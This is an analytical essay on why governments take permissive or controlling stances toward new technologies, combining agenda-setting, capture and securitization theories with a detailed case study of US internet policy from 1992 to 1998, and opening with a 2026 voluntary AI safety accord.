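# What determines whether governments take a permissive or controlling stance toward a new technology

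## What a regulatory stance is and how scholars explain it

A regulatory stance is a government's general position on a technology. Some governments let firms release a new product and deal with any harm afterwards, while others require permission, tests or disclosure first. Every government has a stance on every technology in its territory, even if it does nothing, and officials often settle on one before anybody knows much about the technology's effects. Political scientists, economists and scholars of international security attribute these choices to different causes.

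On July 1, 1997, President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a White House statement of internet policy whose first principle was "The private sector should lead." The framework recommended that governments encourage self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Twenty-nine years later, on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Officials announced no means of enforcing the promises, according to Duball's *White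 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The 1997 drafters noted a fear among businesses that regulation would "stifle" internet commerce, and on the day of the 2026 accord Trump likewise promised never to "stifle" AI. But in 1997 the White House was describing a market that many shoppers had yet to try, while the 2026 signatories attended a meeting meant to calm public fear after a run of AI hacking incidents. Why did both administrations start from the industry's own promises, and why have American officials not done the same with new medicines?

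### Three questions that define a stance

Regulatory stances can be compared by asking three questions. Must a firm get permission before release? Must the firm prove that the product is safe, or must the government prove that it does harm? Who pays when harm occurs? Under a permissive stance, firms may release products by default, and the government acts, if at all, after someone has shown harm. Under a controlling stance, release, export or use depends on prior approval, testing or other binding conditions.

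The United States takes a controlling stance toward new drugs and a permissive one toward most new phone apps. A company with a new drug must run trials and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works before selling it. If patients are harmed anyway, they can sue. Apple or Google may check a new app, but no federal agency reviews most apps before release. If an app cheats people, the Federal Trade Commission can go to court, where it bears the burden of proof. Users often bear their own losses because they agreed to terms that limit what they can claim. The stance also depends on what the app does. A calorie counter needs no federal approval, but an app that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose counts as a medical device and needs FDA clearance.

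The three answers can differ. A legislature can let anyone release a product but make the seller pay for every injury, which is permissive on the first question and harsh on the third. It can also license an industry strictly but cap what victims recover. The AI accord of 2026 is permissive on the first question. On the second, it asks firms to hire someone to check them, a small step toward making developers show their work. None of its reported steps settles who pays. Stances are therefore matters of degree, and the rules in force are a better guide to them than speeches. Spending is a separate matter, since a government can subsidize a technology and control it at the same time.

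### When officials pay attention

Governments ignore most issues most of the time. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others do not. The best-known account of it is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington and found that policymaking rarely followed an orderly sequence in which officials notice a problem, compare remedies and pick one.

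Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of 1972, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In that model the problems, solutions, participants and decision opportunities in an organization exist independently of each other and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon sorted national politics into three such streams:

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a thing they ought to fix, because a statistic worsens, a disaster strikes or complaints arrive about an existing program.
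- In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and companies draft proposals and pick holes in them. Proposals that look workable, affordable and decent tend to survive.
- The politics stream consists of the public mood, elections and the pressure of organized groups.

Each stream develops on its own schedule. A policy window is the short period when a recognized problem, a ready proposal and a favorable mood coincide, and Kingdon called the people who use it to join the three "policy entrepreneurs". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out a remedy from scratch, so the remedy may have to exist beforehand. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as a tool for ambiguous situations, in which people can think about the same problem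 in more than one way. New technologies nearly always create such situations.

American drug law is a clear example. Reformers had brought a food and drug bill to Congress in 1933, but it stalled for years. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that its chemist had dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required a safety test. The FDA could seize the product only because it was labeled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. Congress then added a requirement that new drugs be shown to be safe before sale, and passed the bill in June 1938. The deaths supplied the problem and the mood for passing a bill that reformers had first proposed five years earlier.

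Scholars have kept extending the framework, including to stages of policymaking that come after the agenda is set, as Zohlnhöfer and Herweg describe in *Alive and Kicking at 40*. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, counts it among the field's biggest successes but calls its foundations "shaky". The framework is also hard to test, which matters a good deal for explaining stances. After a law has passed, a historian can almost always find a problem, a proposal and a mood that preceded it, so few cases count against the framework.

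Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the disasters in Kingdon's problem stream, which Birkland called focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or suggestive of worse harm to come. Officials and the public learn of them at the same moment, so officials and industry lose their usual head start in describing what happened. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that an event's size did not determine its effect. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress over liability for oil spills because environmental groups were ready to explain what it meant. Hurricanes kill more people but had no comparable group of advocates.

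Public attention to an issue also fades, a pattern Anthony Downs called the "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay. At first, experts know about a problem but the public does not. Then some event alarms people, who are also very confident that society can solve the problem. Next they learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangement that causes the problem. Interest declines and afterward revives only occasionally. Downs noticed, however, that agencies and programs created while interest was high usually outlast it. A technology's first rules may therefore reflect how people felt at one particular time.

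Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a larger theory around those leftovers in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their account, a small set of officials, legislators and firms can control a policy for decades with the support of a policy image and a venue. The policy image is the mixture of fact and feeling through which the public understands the subject. The venue is the body with authority to decide it, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state. While the image stays favorable and the venue stays friendly, policy changes in small steps. Opponents who lose in one venue look for another and promote a new image, for example by presenting pesticides as poison rather than as a source of bigger harvests. New venues attract new critics, whose complaints worsen the image further, and a policy that had barely changed in twenty years can collapse in three. Baumgartner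 and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from the study of fossils.

They also distinguished two ways for an issue to reach the agenda. It can arrive on a wave of enthusiasm, after which government tends to build institutions that promote it, or on a wave of criticism, as opponents take it to hostile audiences. This distinction is the most useful one in the literature for explaining a government's first stance. Kingdon, Birkland and Downs mainly explain when officials act. The direction officials take depends on what they believe they are dealing with and who is pressing them.

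### What officials take the problem to be

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some parts of it more prominent than others. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave the standard account in 1993, arguing that a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy.

Two reactions to the race to build stronger AI systems, both reported by Rugaber and colleagues in September 2026, illustrate all four. Trump described a contest between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no "second place". In that description, the problem is falling behind, the likely cause is anything that slows American firms, the good outcome is winning, and the remedy is to leave the firms alone. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that the race pushes developers into unsafe decisions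 that harm the American people, and his remedies were legal liability and regulation. Trump's description gives people little reason to want a regulator, while those who accept Pascal's have little reason to trust an accord.

Officials can choose a stance for other reasons and then adopt a frame that suits it. A frame therefore explains a decision only if it came before the decision and people with different interests also adopted it.

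Security is the frame with the largest consequences. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School argue that issues become security matters through speech. A speaker with authority declares that something valuable, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains room to set ordinary rules aside, for instance by acting in secret or skipping the usual debate. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call this securitization, and they distinguish an attempt from a success because the audience can refuse. Didier Bigo and other critics reply that the theory relies too heavily on speeches. They argue that much security policy grows out of the daily routine of police, intelligence and customs officials, who classify issues as security matters without any dramatic announcement.

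Security framing of a technology can also mean two different things. Officials may present the technology as a threat, as when an enemy might use it, or as an asset that the nation must have before its rivals do. The first description supports controls. The second can support looser rules and funding for domestic firms, along with restrictions on foreign buyers. A prediction based on security framing that ignores this difference would fit any outcome.

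### Who gains from the rules

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An industry can seek subsidies, fixed prices, barriers against new entrants, and curbs on substitutes from the state. It often gets them because its members are few and each has a lot at stake, while the customers who pay are numerous and each loses too little to bother finding out.

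Stigler used trucks, then a new technology, for one of his tests. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take freight from the railroads. Stigler found that the limits depended partly on the quality of the highways, as they would if they were meant to protect the roads. But states also set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. An incumbent, a firm already established when the rules are written, may thus favor control because the new technology threatens its business. An incumbent that sells the new technology usually wants freedom at first, but may later favor licenses if they keep smaller rivals out.

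The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that Stigler had mistaken one kind of regulatory politics for all of it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson sorted proposed rules by who would benefit and who would bear the burden.

| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight it out | Entrepreneurial politics: the rule passes only if an advocate rouses the public |
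| **Many pay** | Client politics: the winners get their rule quietly | Majoritarian politics: neither side organizes much, and general opinion decides |

Stigler's truck limits belong to client politics, or to interest-group politics in the states where farmers fought back. The 1938 drug law is an example of entrepreneurial politics. Everyone who takes medicine gained a little, manufacturers bore the cost, and the law passed only after more than 100 deaths. Safety rules for a new technology usually fall into this category too. This is a reason to expect governments to start out permissive, because firms already know what a rule would cost them, while future victims don't yet know they will be harmed.

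An issue's place in Wilson's grid depends on how people see its costs and benefits, so framing can change it. A firm moves an issue to another box when it persuades legislators that a rule would cost every household something.

### Four predictions

These theories give little weight to the law already in force when a technology appears. Yet whether an existing statute covers a new product can matter a great deal, as the insulin app shows. Scholars of institutions call the broader tendency path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes later departures from it harder. Existing law is therefore a fourth possible explanation for a government's first stance, alongside harm, lobbying and security framing. Each explanation should leave evidence that could show it to be wrong.

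If salient harm sets the stance, controlling stances should follow visible injuries from the technology itself, and permissive stances should appear where nobody has yet been hurt. Officials should cite the event at the time, and the rules should address that kind of injury. Controls that predate any accident, or a well-known accident after which nothing changed, would be evidence against this explanation. Only past harm can count, because officials always fear some future harm, and counting that fear would make every control confirm the prediction. This restriction matters most early in a technology's life, when, as David Collingridge observed in 1980, the technology is easiest to steer and least understood.

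The influence of lobbying is harder to establish, because a government that does what an industry wants may have wanted the same thing anyway. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars allege capture too freely. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. To test whether lobbying shaped a government's first stance, researchers would look for officials who changed position after firms approached them, or for industry drafts that reappear in the rules. The lobbying explanation fails where a united and well-funded industry lost, or where officials chose their stance before there was an industry to lobby them. Researchers also have to identify the incumbent in advance, because sellers of the new technology should push for permission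 by default, while firms that it threatens should push for control.

If security concerns explain a government's stance, defense, intelligence or export officials should lead the decision and claim powers that the government does not use on ordinary products. The rules should sort people by nationality or allegiance more than by how carefully they behave. A technology that officials describe mainly as a threat should be controlled, while one they describe mainly as an asset should be permitted at home but restricted at the border. If security officials pressed their case and lost, or if a government with no security argument adopted the same rules, something other than security explains the stance.

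Inherited law gives the most mechanical prediction of the four, that a government's first stance should be whatever the nearest existing statute prescribes. Early disputes should then be about which category the product belongs to. Countries with different statutes should treat the same technology differently even when their publics are equally worried, and products of very unequal danger should be treated the same when the law puts them in one category. Cases where officials consider the obvious category and reject it weaken this prediction. The fourth principle of the 1997 framework is an open attempt to do this, stating that 60 years of rules for telephones, radio and television "may not fit the Internet".

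The four factors can also work together. A harm may determine when a government regulates while lobbying determines the content of the rules, as Kingdon's streams would suggest. The predictions can rule out the claim that one factor alone explains a government's stance, because a factor equally present in permissive and controlling cases cannot explain the difference between them.

### How far seven cases can test them

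Scholars have studied seven cases closely enough to test the predictions: American internet policy in the 1990s, encryption, nuclear power, genetic engineering, and AI in the United States, the European Union and China. Four factors, each present or absent, make sixteen combinations, so seven cases cannot cover them all, and at least nine combinations will have no example. The cases are also not independent. Three concern AI in the same years, with officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing watching what the others did, and five are wholly or partly American.

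Hindsight also distorts explanations of why governments took a particular stance. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it ended. Those readers rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had changed their judgment. Historians of technology policy always know the outcome, so the same lobbying campaign looks decisive to them if a permissive law followed and minor if a strict one did.

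Technologies usually become famous cases because people fought over them, and historians rarely study those that came into use without a fight. In 1990, the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly this kind of selection can mislead. Several studies of fast-growing economies had concluded that repressing labor helps a poor country grow. When Geddes added the countries that had not grown fast, most of the pattern disappeared. Studying only seven well-known technologies could lead to the same kind of error, most likely by exaggerating the part that accidents and public alarm play.

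Baumgartner and Jones developed their theory partly by studying the American nuclear industry, and Birkland's four kinds of disaster include nuclear accidents. If nuclear power fits their ideas, that is partly because they used it to develop them.

A few cases can still refute a claim that something always or never happens, since one clear exception is enough. Within a single case, dates are the best evidence. If a government wrote its controls in March and the accident came in May, the accident did not cause them, even if ministers later remembered it that way. But written records are uneven. Lobbyists seldom keep minutes of their conversations and security agencies classify theirs, while statutes and court rulings are easy to find. Inherited law will therefore tend to look more influential than it was, and lobbying less.

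## The hands-off internet policy, 1992 to 1998

The Clinton administration took office wanting the government to build the country's fastest computer networks. At an economic conference in Little Rock, Arkansas, in December 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore said the networks should be "built by the federal government and then transitioned into private industry". Robert Allen, chairman of AT&T, argued at the same meeting that private companies should build them. By July 1997 the White House had gone further than Allen asked and, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, said the private sector should also lead in writing the rules for online trade.

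Leslie Simon, a retired IBM executive, called this "an extraordinary turnabout" in *Present at the Creation* (1998). Simon thought that Clinton and Gore had kept their political beliefs and had discovered that the internet was much bigger than they supposed. But the administration also saw its health care plan fail and its party lose Congress in 1994, and either defeat could have taught it to regulate less. The dates help to separate these explanations.

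### Why the administration changed its mind

Gore's 1992 remark was about who should build networks, while the Framework was mostly about who should govern trade on them. The administration decided early who should do the building. John Kamensky, who worked on Gore's program to reform the federal bureaucracy, recalls that by the summer of 1993 officials had agreed that the government should neither "own" nor "regulate" the emerging internet. He was recalling this long afterward, but other evidence is consistent with his account. In September 1993 the administration published an *Agenda for Action* that left private firms to build and run what it called the information infrastructure. Irving (1999), an assistant secretary of commerce, said he had spent six years urging regulators to "resist the urge" to regulate.

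The Clinton administration had given up on building networks itself by the summer of 1993, probably because of money. Clinton's advisers had agreed before the inauguration that cutting the deficit must come first, as Magaziner (2023) recalled in *Interview with Ira Magaziner*, and telephone and cable companies were offering to pay for networks themselves. The spread of the World Wide Web, the failure of health reform and the Democrats' loss of Congress cannot explain the decision, because they all came later.

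The government also gave up the network it already had. The National Science Foundation paid for the internet's main long-distance lines, the NSFNET backbone, and barred most commercial traffic from them. Congress loosened that restriction in 1992, and commercial carriers took over when the foundation shut the backbone down on April 30, 1995. After that, officials could no longer control behavior on the network by setting conditions for its use and would have needed new rules for private firms.

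Meanwhile the Web gave ordinary people a reason to go online. Tim Berners-Lee had invented it at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and in 1993 Marc Andreessen and other programmers at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that let people move around the Web by clicking. At the Framework's launch, Clinton said that only physicists had been using the Web when he became president and that about 50 million people were now on the internet (White House, *Remarks by the President in Announcement of Electronic Commerce Initiative*, 1997). Simon's explanation works much better for 1997 than for 1993, because by 1997 officials could point to a growing industry that had managed without their rules.

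Ira Magaziner, the business consultant who led the work on the Framework, had earlier led a failed health reform effort with Hillary Clinton. In January 1993 Bill Clinton put the two of them in charge of a plan to insure every American. Kirk O'Donnell, a friend who knew Washington, advised Magaziner to ask for a different job because so many wealthy interest groups would fight the plan. The American Prospect describes how Magaziner kept the capital's veteran health experts out and reserved the main decisions for the Clintons and himself. The plan failed in Congress in September 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Blame for Health Plan's Collapse Falls Everywhere* (1994) blamed the task force, the interest groups, Congress and the public.

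Magaziner ran the internet project in the opposite way. His team posted 18 drafts online and invited comments from anyone. He told Harris, in *Ira Magaziner*, that White House colleagues feared critics would attack the policy before its release. The team adopted between 50 and 70 suggestions, many from people it would never have met in Washington. The evidence that defeat changed his beliefs is weaker. He told Harris that he still wanted the government to guarantee everyone affordable health care. He thought markets worked badly in medicine but very well on the internet.

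In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, and any new regulatory agency would have needed their votes. The administration negotiated the Telecommunications Act of 1996 with them, and in a White House memo that October aides listed it as the first major telecommunications reform in 62 years. Gary Chapman, an academic at the University of Texas, complained to Washington Technology (1997) that Clinton and Gore had taken over the Republicans' pro-business policies. But Irving's speeches began more than a year before the Republicans took control, so the administration already favored the hands-off policy when the election closed off the alternatives.

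### The legal category the internet inherited

Existing law also suited a hands-off policy. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made telephone companies serve all customers on fair terms and supervised their prices. In the 1960s businesses began renting time on distant computers over telephone lines, and the FCC had to decide whether this was telephone service. It worked out an answer in three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries, which began in 1966 and led to decisions in 1971, 1980 and 1986.

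The 1980 decision separated basic services from enhanced services, a distinction that later mattered for the internet. A basic service carries a customer's information without changing it. An enhanced service uses computers to act on the content or form of that information, supplies the customer with different information, or lets the customer interact with stored information. The FCC kept basic services under telephone regulation but did not regulate enhanced services, so a firm could start one without a license and set its own prices. Telephone companies could sell enhanced services too, but they had to let competitors use their lines on equal terms. Internet providers counted as enhanced services because they stored their customers' mail and fetched pages for them.

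The FCC also spared internet providers a large expense. In 1983, as the breakup of AT&T approached, it set per-minute fees, called access charges, that long-distance companies would pay local telephone companies for starting and finishing calls, but it exempted enhanced services. When it proposed to end the exemption in 1987, computer users sent thousands of letters opposing what they called a modem tax, and the FCC backed down the next year. An internet provider could therefore rent ordinary business lines for a flat monthly fee. Its customers reached it with a local call, which in most American homes cost nothing extra however long it lasted. In May 1997, two months before the Framework appeared, the FCC again refused the local companies' request to end the exemption.

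The inherited-law explanation fits this case well. Magaziner's team presented its policy as a break with the rules for telephones and broadcasting, but the telephone rules had excluded services like the internet for 17 years. The administration endorsed a permissive stance that the FCC had taken when almost nobody outside universities and the military had heard of the internet.

That stance also depended on a good deal of regulation. Most households had one local telephone company, and the FCC required it to carry calls to internet providers. This requirement let thousands of small providers reach those households and made possible the competition that Magaziner admired.

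### What the White House proposed

Eighteen federal agencies worked on the Framework, with advice from many companies and trade associations, according to a newsletter by the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). The drafters set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
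3. Where governments must act, they should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
4. Governments should recognize what is unique about the internet.
5. The rules should be the same across borders.

They then applied the principles to nine issues, with quite different results.

| Issue | What the Framework's authors proposed |
|---|---|
| Tariffs and taxes | No tariffs on products delivered online and no new taxes on internet commerce |
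| Electronic payments | Watch experiments case by case for now, with government action possible later |
| Commercial code | An international code for online contracts and signatures |
| Intellectual property | New copyright treaties, with laws to carry them out |
| Privacy | Industry codes, with a warning that government might step in |
| Security | Industry standards for encryption, but with a way for police to recover keys |
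| Telecommunications | Competition in foreign telephone markets |
| Content | Ratings and filters in place of censorship |
| Technical standards | Left to the market |

The policy let anyone open an online shop without prior permission. The government would pursue fraud after it happened instead of requiring proof in advance. In a less often quoted passage on who should pay for harm, the White House recommended that courts generally enforce the liability rules that buyers and sellers chose in their contracts, though the seller would usually write the contract.

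Magaziner gave his reasons in several interviews. In *The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, from November 1997, he described two models his team could have followed. In the telephone and broadcasting model, governments own an industry or regulate it heavily. In the other, buyers and sellers make their own bargains and the government supplies contract law. Governments had regulated broadcasters because frequencies were scarce, and telephone companies because the first networks cost so much that each market ended up with one firm. The internet had almost unlimited capacity, he said, and companies from half a dozen industries were competing to build it.

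Magaziner also thought that firms would protect the public in their own interest. Shoppers would avoid sites that misused their personal details, so sites would sign up to a code of conduct and display a seal to prove it. The organization that issued the seal would audit them. This would work only if customers noticed the seals and cared about them, and Magaziner acknowledged that it was a forecast. In USINFO's *An Interview with Ira Magaziner*, he conceded in 1998 that "We don't yet have a satisfactory system".

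Even supporters of the policy could object to its framing. Postrel (1997) warned in *Their Own Worst Enemies* that arguing for internet freedom because the internet was new meant conceding that the old rules had been right for the old media. Magaziner did not make that concession, and told Harris that telephones and broadcasting should also become market-based industries within a couple of years.

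The Framework bound only the executive branch, as the Wiley newsletter reminded clients, so Congress, the courts and the states could depart from it. Simon recalls that companies, having agreed to regulate themselves, first thought this meant they should keep selling products while Washington removed obstacles. Officials meant that companies should deal with the complaints about privacy and pornography that were reaching the White House.

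### Froomkin's objection

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, first criticized the Framework for leaving the government's controls on encryption in place. In *Of Governments and Governance* (1999), he admitted that he had overlooked a larger fault, which was that the drafters said much about which rules they wanted but little about who should make them. They promised minimal rules but proposed treaties, an international commercial code and new bodies to run parts of the internet. Froomkin expected some companies to have more freedom in negotiating these rules than in the marketplace the rules would govern.

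Froomkin had watched such a negotiation from the inside, as the "public interest representative" on an expert panel of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. He disclosed that this role might bias him. Partly at the American government's request, WIPO was drafting a way to settle disputes between trademark owners and people who had registered similar internet addresses. Under its interim plan, everyone who registered a .com address would have to accept arbitration in which the loser paid the costs. ICANN, a new private corporation that was taking over the address system, could impose the plan by contract, without a vote in any legislature. The hearings Froomkin attended usually drew fewer than 100 people, nearly all of them trademark lawyers or internet providers, except in Washington, where he had organized a publicity campaign.

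Magaziner answered that governments could not do the job. He said in 1998 that tens of thousands of websites appeared every week and that no agency could monitor them all, even with a thousand pages of privacy law. He also argued that intergovernmental bodies were too slow to run the address system. The difficulty of monitoring websites is a good argument against government inspectors, but Froomkin had instead proposed that experts write model laws and elected legislatures pass them.

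A better reply to Froomkin is that anyone could comment on the Framework, while elected legislatures had a poor record on the internet. Froomkin conceded that American lawmaking also shows signs of capture by interested groups, and he praised the White House for refusing to negotiate internationally over free speech. But WIPO had also posted its drafts and taken comments, and few people outside the trademark business noticed. When Congress votes on a bill, the press and the opposition have a reason to read it. Magaziner has the stronger case on pornography, but Froomkin has the stronger case on copyright, where the administration used a treaty to revive a proposal that Congress had failed to pass.

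### The pornography scare of 1995

Pornography was the early internet's closest thing to a salient harm. Nobody had died, but parents could see for themselves what their children might find. In February 1995 Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, introduced a bill to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors over computer networks. He showed colleagues a blue binder of pictures printed from the internet. The Justice Department warned in May that his wording could hamper the prosecution of obscenity under existing law. On June 14 the Senate added his proposal to its telecommunications bill by 84 votes to 16.

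*Time* magazine's "Cyberporn" cover story reached newsstands 12 days after that vote, so it cannot have influenced the Senate's decision, although histories of the scare often put it at the center. Senator Charles Grassley did use the article to promote a bill of his own. It relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, who had surveyed 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips. Rimm reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures in the internet discussion groups he examined were pornographic. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University soon showed that almost all of Rimm's items came from private adult bulletin boards that charged for access, and that the discussion groups carrying such pictures accounted for less than half of one percent of messages on the internet. *Time* acknowledged the criticism within weeks.

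The House of Representatives started from a different worry. Online services that tried to remove offensive material were at greater legal risk than those that never looked for it. On May 24, 1995, a New York judge had ruled against Prodigy, a service with about two million subscribers. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had sued after an anonymous user accused it of fraud on a Prodigy message board. In 1991 a federal judge had ruled for another service, CompuServe, in a similar case because it didn't review what its users posted. Prodigy did review posts, to keep its boards fit for families, so the New York judge treated it as a publisher responsible for what users posted.

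Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling. Under it, no online service would count as the publisher of what somebody else posted, and a service could remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable for what it missed. The House adopted it on August 4, 1995, by 420 votes to 4. Its sponsors presented it as another way to protect children, by freeing companies to clean up their own services, and they also wanted to keep regulators out. It did more than any other measure of the period to settle who is liable for online harm. The victim could sue the person who wrote the post, but usually not the company that carried it.

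House and Senate negotiators kept both approaches. The Telecommunications Act that Clinton signed on February 8, 1996, contained the criminal offenses Exon had proposed, under the name Communications Decency Act, and the Cox-Wyden amendment, now known as Section 230. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the same day to block the indecency provisions but did not challenge Section 230.

The Supreme Court struck down those provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* on June 26, 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven justices, found the terms "indecent" and "patently offensive" too vague for a criminal law. He also found that Congress, in shielding children, had suppressed speech that adults had a right to send and receive, even though parents could soon use filters instead. The government had relied on broadcasting precedents, but Stevens replied that these rested partly on the scarcity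 of frequencies and a long history of regulation, neither of which applied to the internet. Citron and Richards, in *Four Principles for Digital Expression (You Won't Believe #3!)*, describe a Court enchanted by a medium in which anyone could become a town crier.

The Framework appeared five days later and endorsed filters in place of censorship, which the Wiley newsletter called a significant change from the position the Justice Department had defended in court. Magaziner's team had chosen this policy before the ruling, while government lawyers were still defending the opposite one. *Washington Technology* had already described a draft, then awaiting Clinton's approval, in which industry would supply filters against pornography.

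The scare partly supports the idea that visible harm produces control. A criminal law followed the alarm and targeted the material that had caused it. But the law lasted only 16 months, and a court blocked its enforcement for most of that time, because opponents could challenge it under the Constitution despite an 84 to 16 vote for it in the Senate. The alarm also did not extend to internet policy as a whole. The same Congress that wanted to jail people for indecent messages wrote in Section 230 that it wished to keep the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

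### What the lobbies wanted and got

Telephone companies had reason to want government control of a rival technology, and some did. In March 1996 a trade association of small long-distance carriers asked the FCC to stop the sale of software for making telephone calls over the internet, but the FCC never granted the request. The large local companies failed to get access charges from internet providers, though other parts of the Telecommunications Act gave them a route into the long-distance business. The established firms were among the most experienced lobbyists in Washington, but they lost where the internet was directly at stake.

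Technology companies mostly got what they wanted. Online services such as America Online and Prodigy had supported the Cox-Wyden amendment. America Online's president, Steve Case, praised the Framework, according to The Independent, and a Hewlett-Packard vice president at the launch told the Los Angeles Times (*Clinton Vows No New Taxes on Internet*) that the White House had "tossed the ball back into our laps". The companies' one large defeat was Clinton's decision to keep restrictions on encryption exports, which the industry uniformly opposed. Security agencies wanted those restrictions, while no comparably powerful agency wanted to control online shopping.

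The communication scholar Meghan Grosse searched the administration's archives and found that the Commerce Department consistently tried to manage the internet on behalf of corporate interests and to keep other governments out. She considers the administration's attention to private interests decisive. Her evidence shows that officials meant to help business. It is weaker proof that lobbying changed their minds, because officials who believed in commerce as an engine of growth would have acted the same way without any visits from companies. The 1993 commitment came before Netscape, Amazon and eBay existed, though AT&T had made its wishes plain in Little Rock. Business opinion also differed across the Atlantic. Cowles (2011), in *Who Writes the Rules of E-Commerce?*, quotes a European executive who found the American companies "completely stuck" on self-regulation.

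Copyright owners sought and got the opposite of a hands-off policy. In September 1995 a group led by Bruce Lehman, the head of the Patent and Trademark Office and a former lawyer for copyright industries, proposed to ban devices that defeat copy protection. It also opposed giving online services any special protection from liability for their customers' copying. Online services, telephone companies, libraries and universities objected, and the bills stalled in Congress in 1996. Lehman took the ban to WIPO in Geneva, where governments agreed in December 1996 to two treaties that required "adequate" legal protection against breaking digital locks. The administration then asked Congress for a law to carry out the treaties. Froomkin had this maneuver in mind when he complained of using international bodies to get results that ordinary legislation would not deliver.

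The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed on October 28, 1998, made it illegal to break the digital locks that protect copyrighted works or to sell tools for doing so. Under a compromise that copyright owners and online services had negotiated for months, a service would owe no damages for its customers' infringements if it promptly removed material when a copyright owner complained. Congress had left copyright out of Section 230, so a service could ignore a complaint about a libel but risked heavy damages if it ignored one about a song. The difference came from lobbying power and had little to do with the severity of the harm, as George Stigler's theory would predict. Record companies and film studios were few, organized and able to count their losses, while people who might be libeled online had no lobby.

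### The laws of October 1998

Cox and Wyden, by then a senator, also wrote the tax bill that the White House wanted. State and local governments fought it. In June 1997 the U.S. Conference of Mayors and other groups helped persuade Wyden to delay it, and the mayor of Fort Wayne, Indiana, told the Los Angeles Times that a federal promise not to tax was different from binding the states. The compromise, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, became law on October 21, 1998. It barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce for three years, a term that Congress later extended. States that already taxed access could continue.

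The act left ordinary sales taxes in place, and Magaziner had said that a purchase should carry the same tax online as in a shop. In practice, online purchases often went untaxed. In 1992 the Supreme Court had ruled, in a case about a mail-order seller of office supplies, that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Customers were supposed to pay the tax themselves but seldom did. California's tax board already estimated the state's losses from mail-order sales at $200 million a year. The ruling gave online shops the same advantage as mail-order sellers, although Congress had never voted to give it to them.

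Congress put the tax moratorium into an enormous spending bill that also contained two laws about children. One was a second attempt at a pornography law, limited this time to commercial websites and material "harmful to minors", and the courts blocked it before anyone could enforce it. The other, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, survived. Magaziner's team had urged industry to deal with the collection of data from children, adding that otherwise "government action may be required."

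In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on what industry had done to protect privacy online. Of about 1,400 websites, more than 85 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent told visitors anything about how they used it. Among 212 sites for children, 89 percent collected personal information and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. *Boxed In* attributes the failure of privacy self-regulation to incentives, since a firm paid for protecting its customers right away but could not be sure of any return. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Magaziner told a meeting in New York that the request was consistent with the hands-off policy, according to Internet News' *Magaziner Addresses New Media Association*.

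The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. It also gave the FTC power to write detailed rules and punish violations. On this narrow subject, the United States moved from acting after harm occurred to requiring permission in advance. For people aged 13 and over, the Clinton administration continued to rely on privacy codes that the industry wrote for itself.

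## The internet policy after 1998

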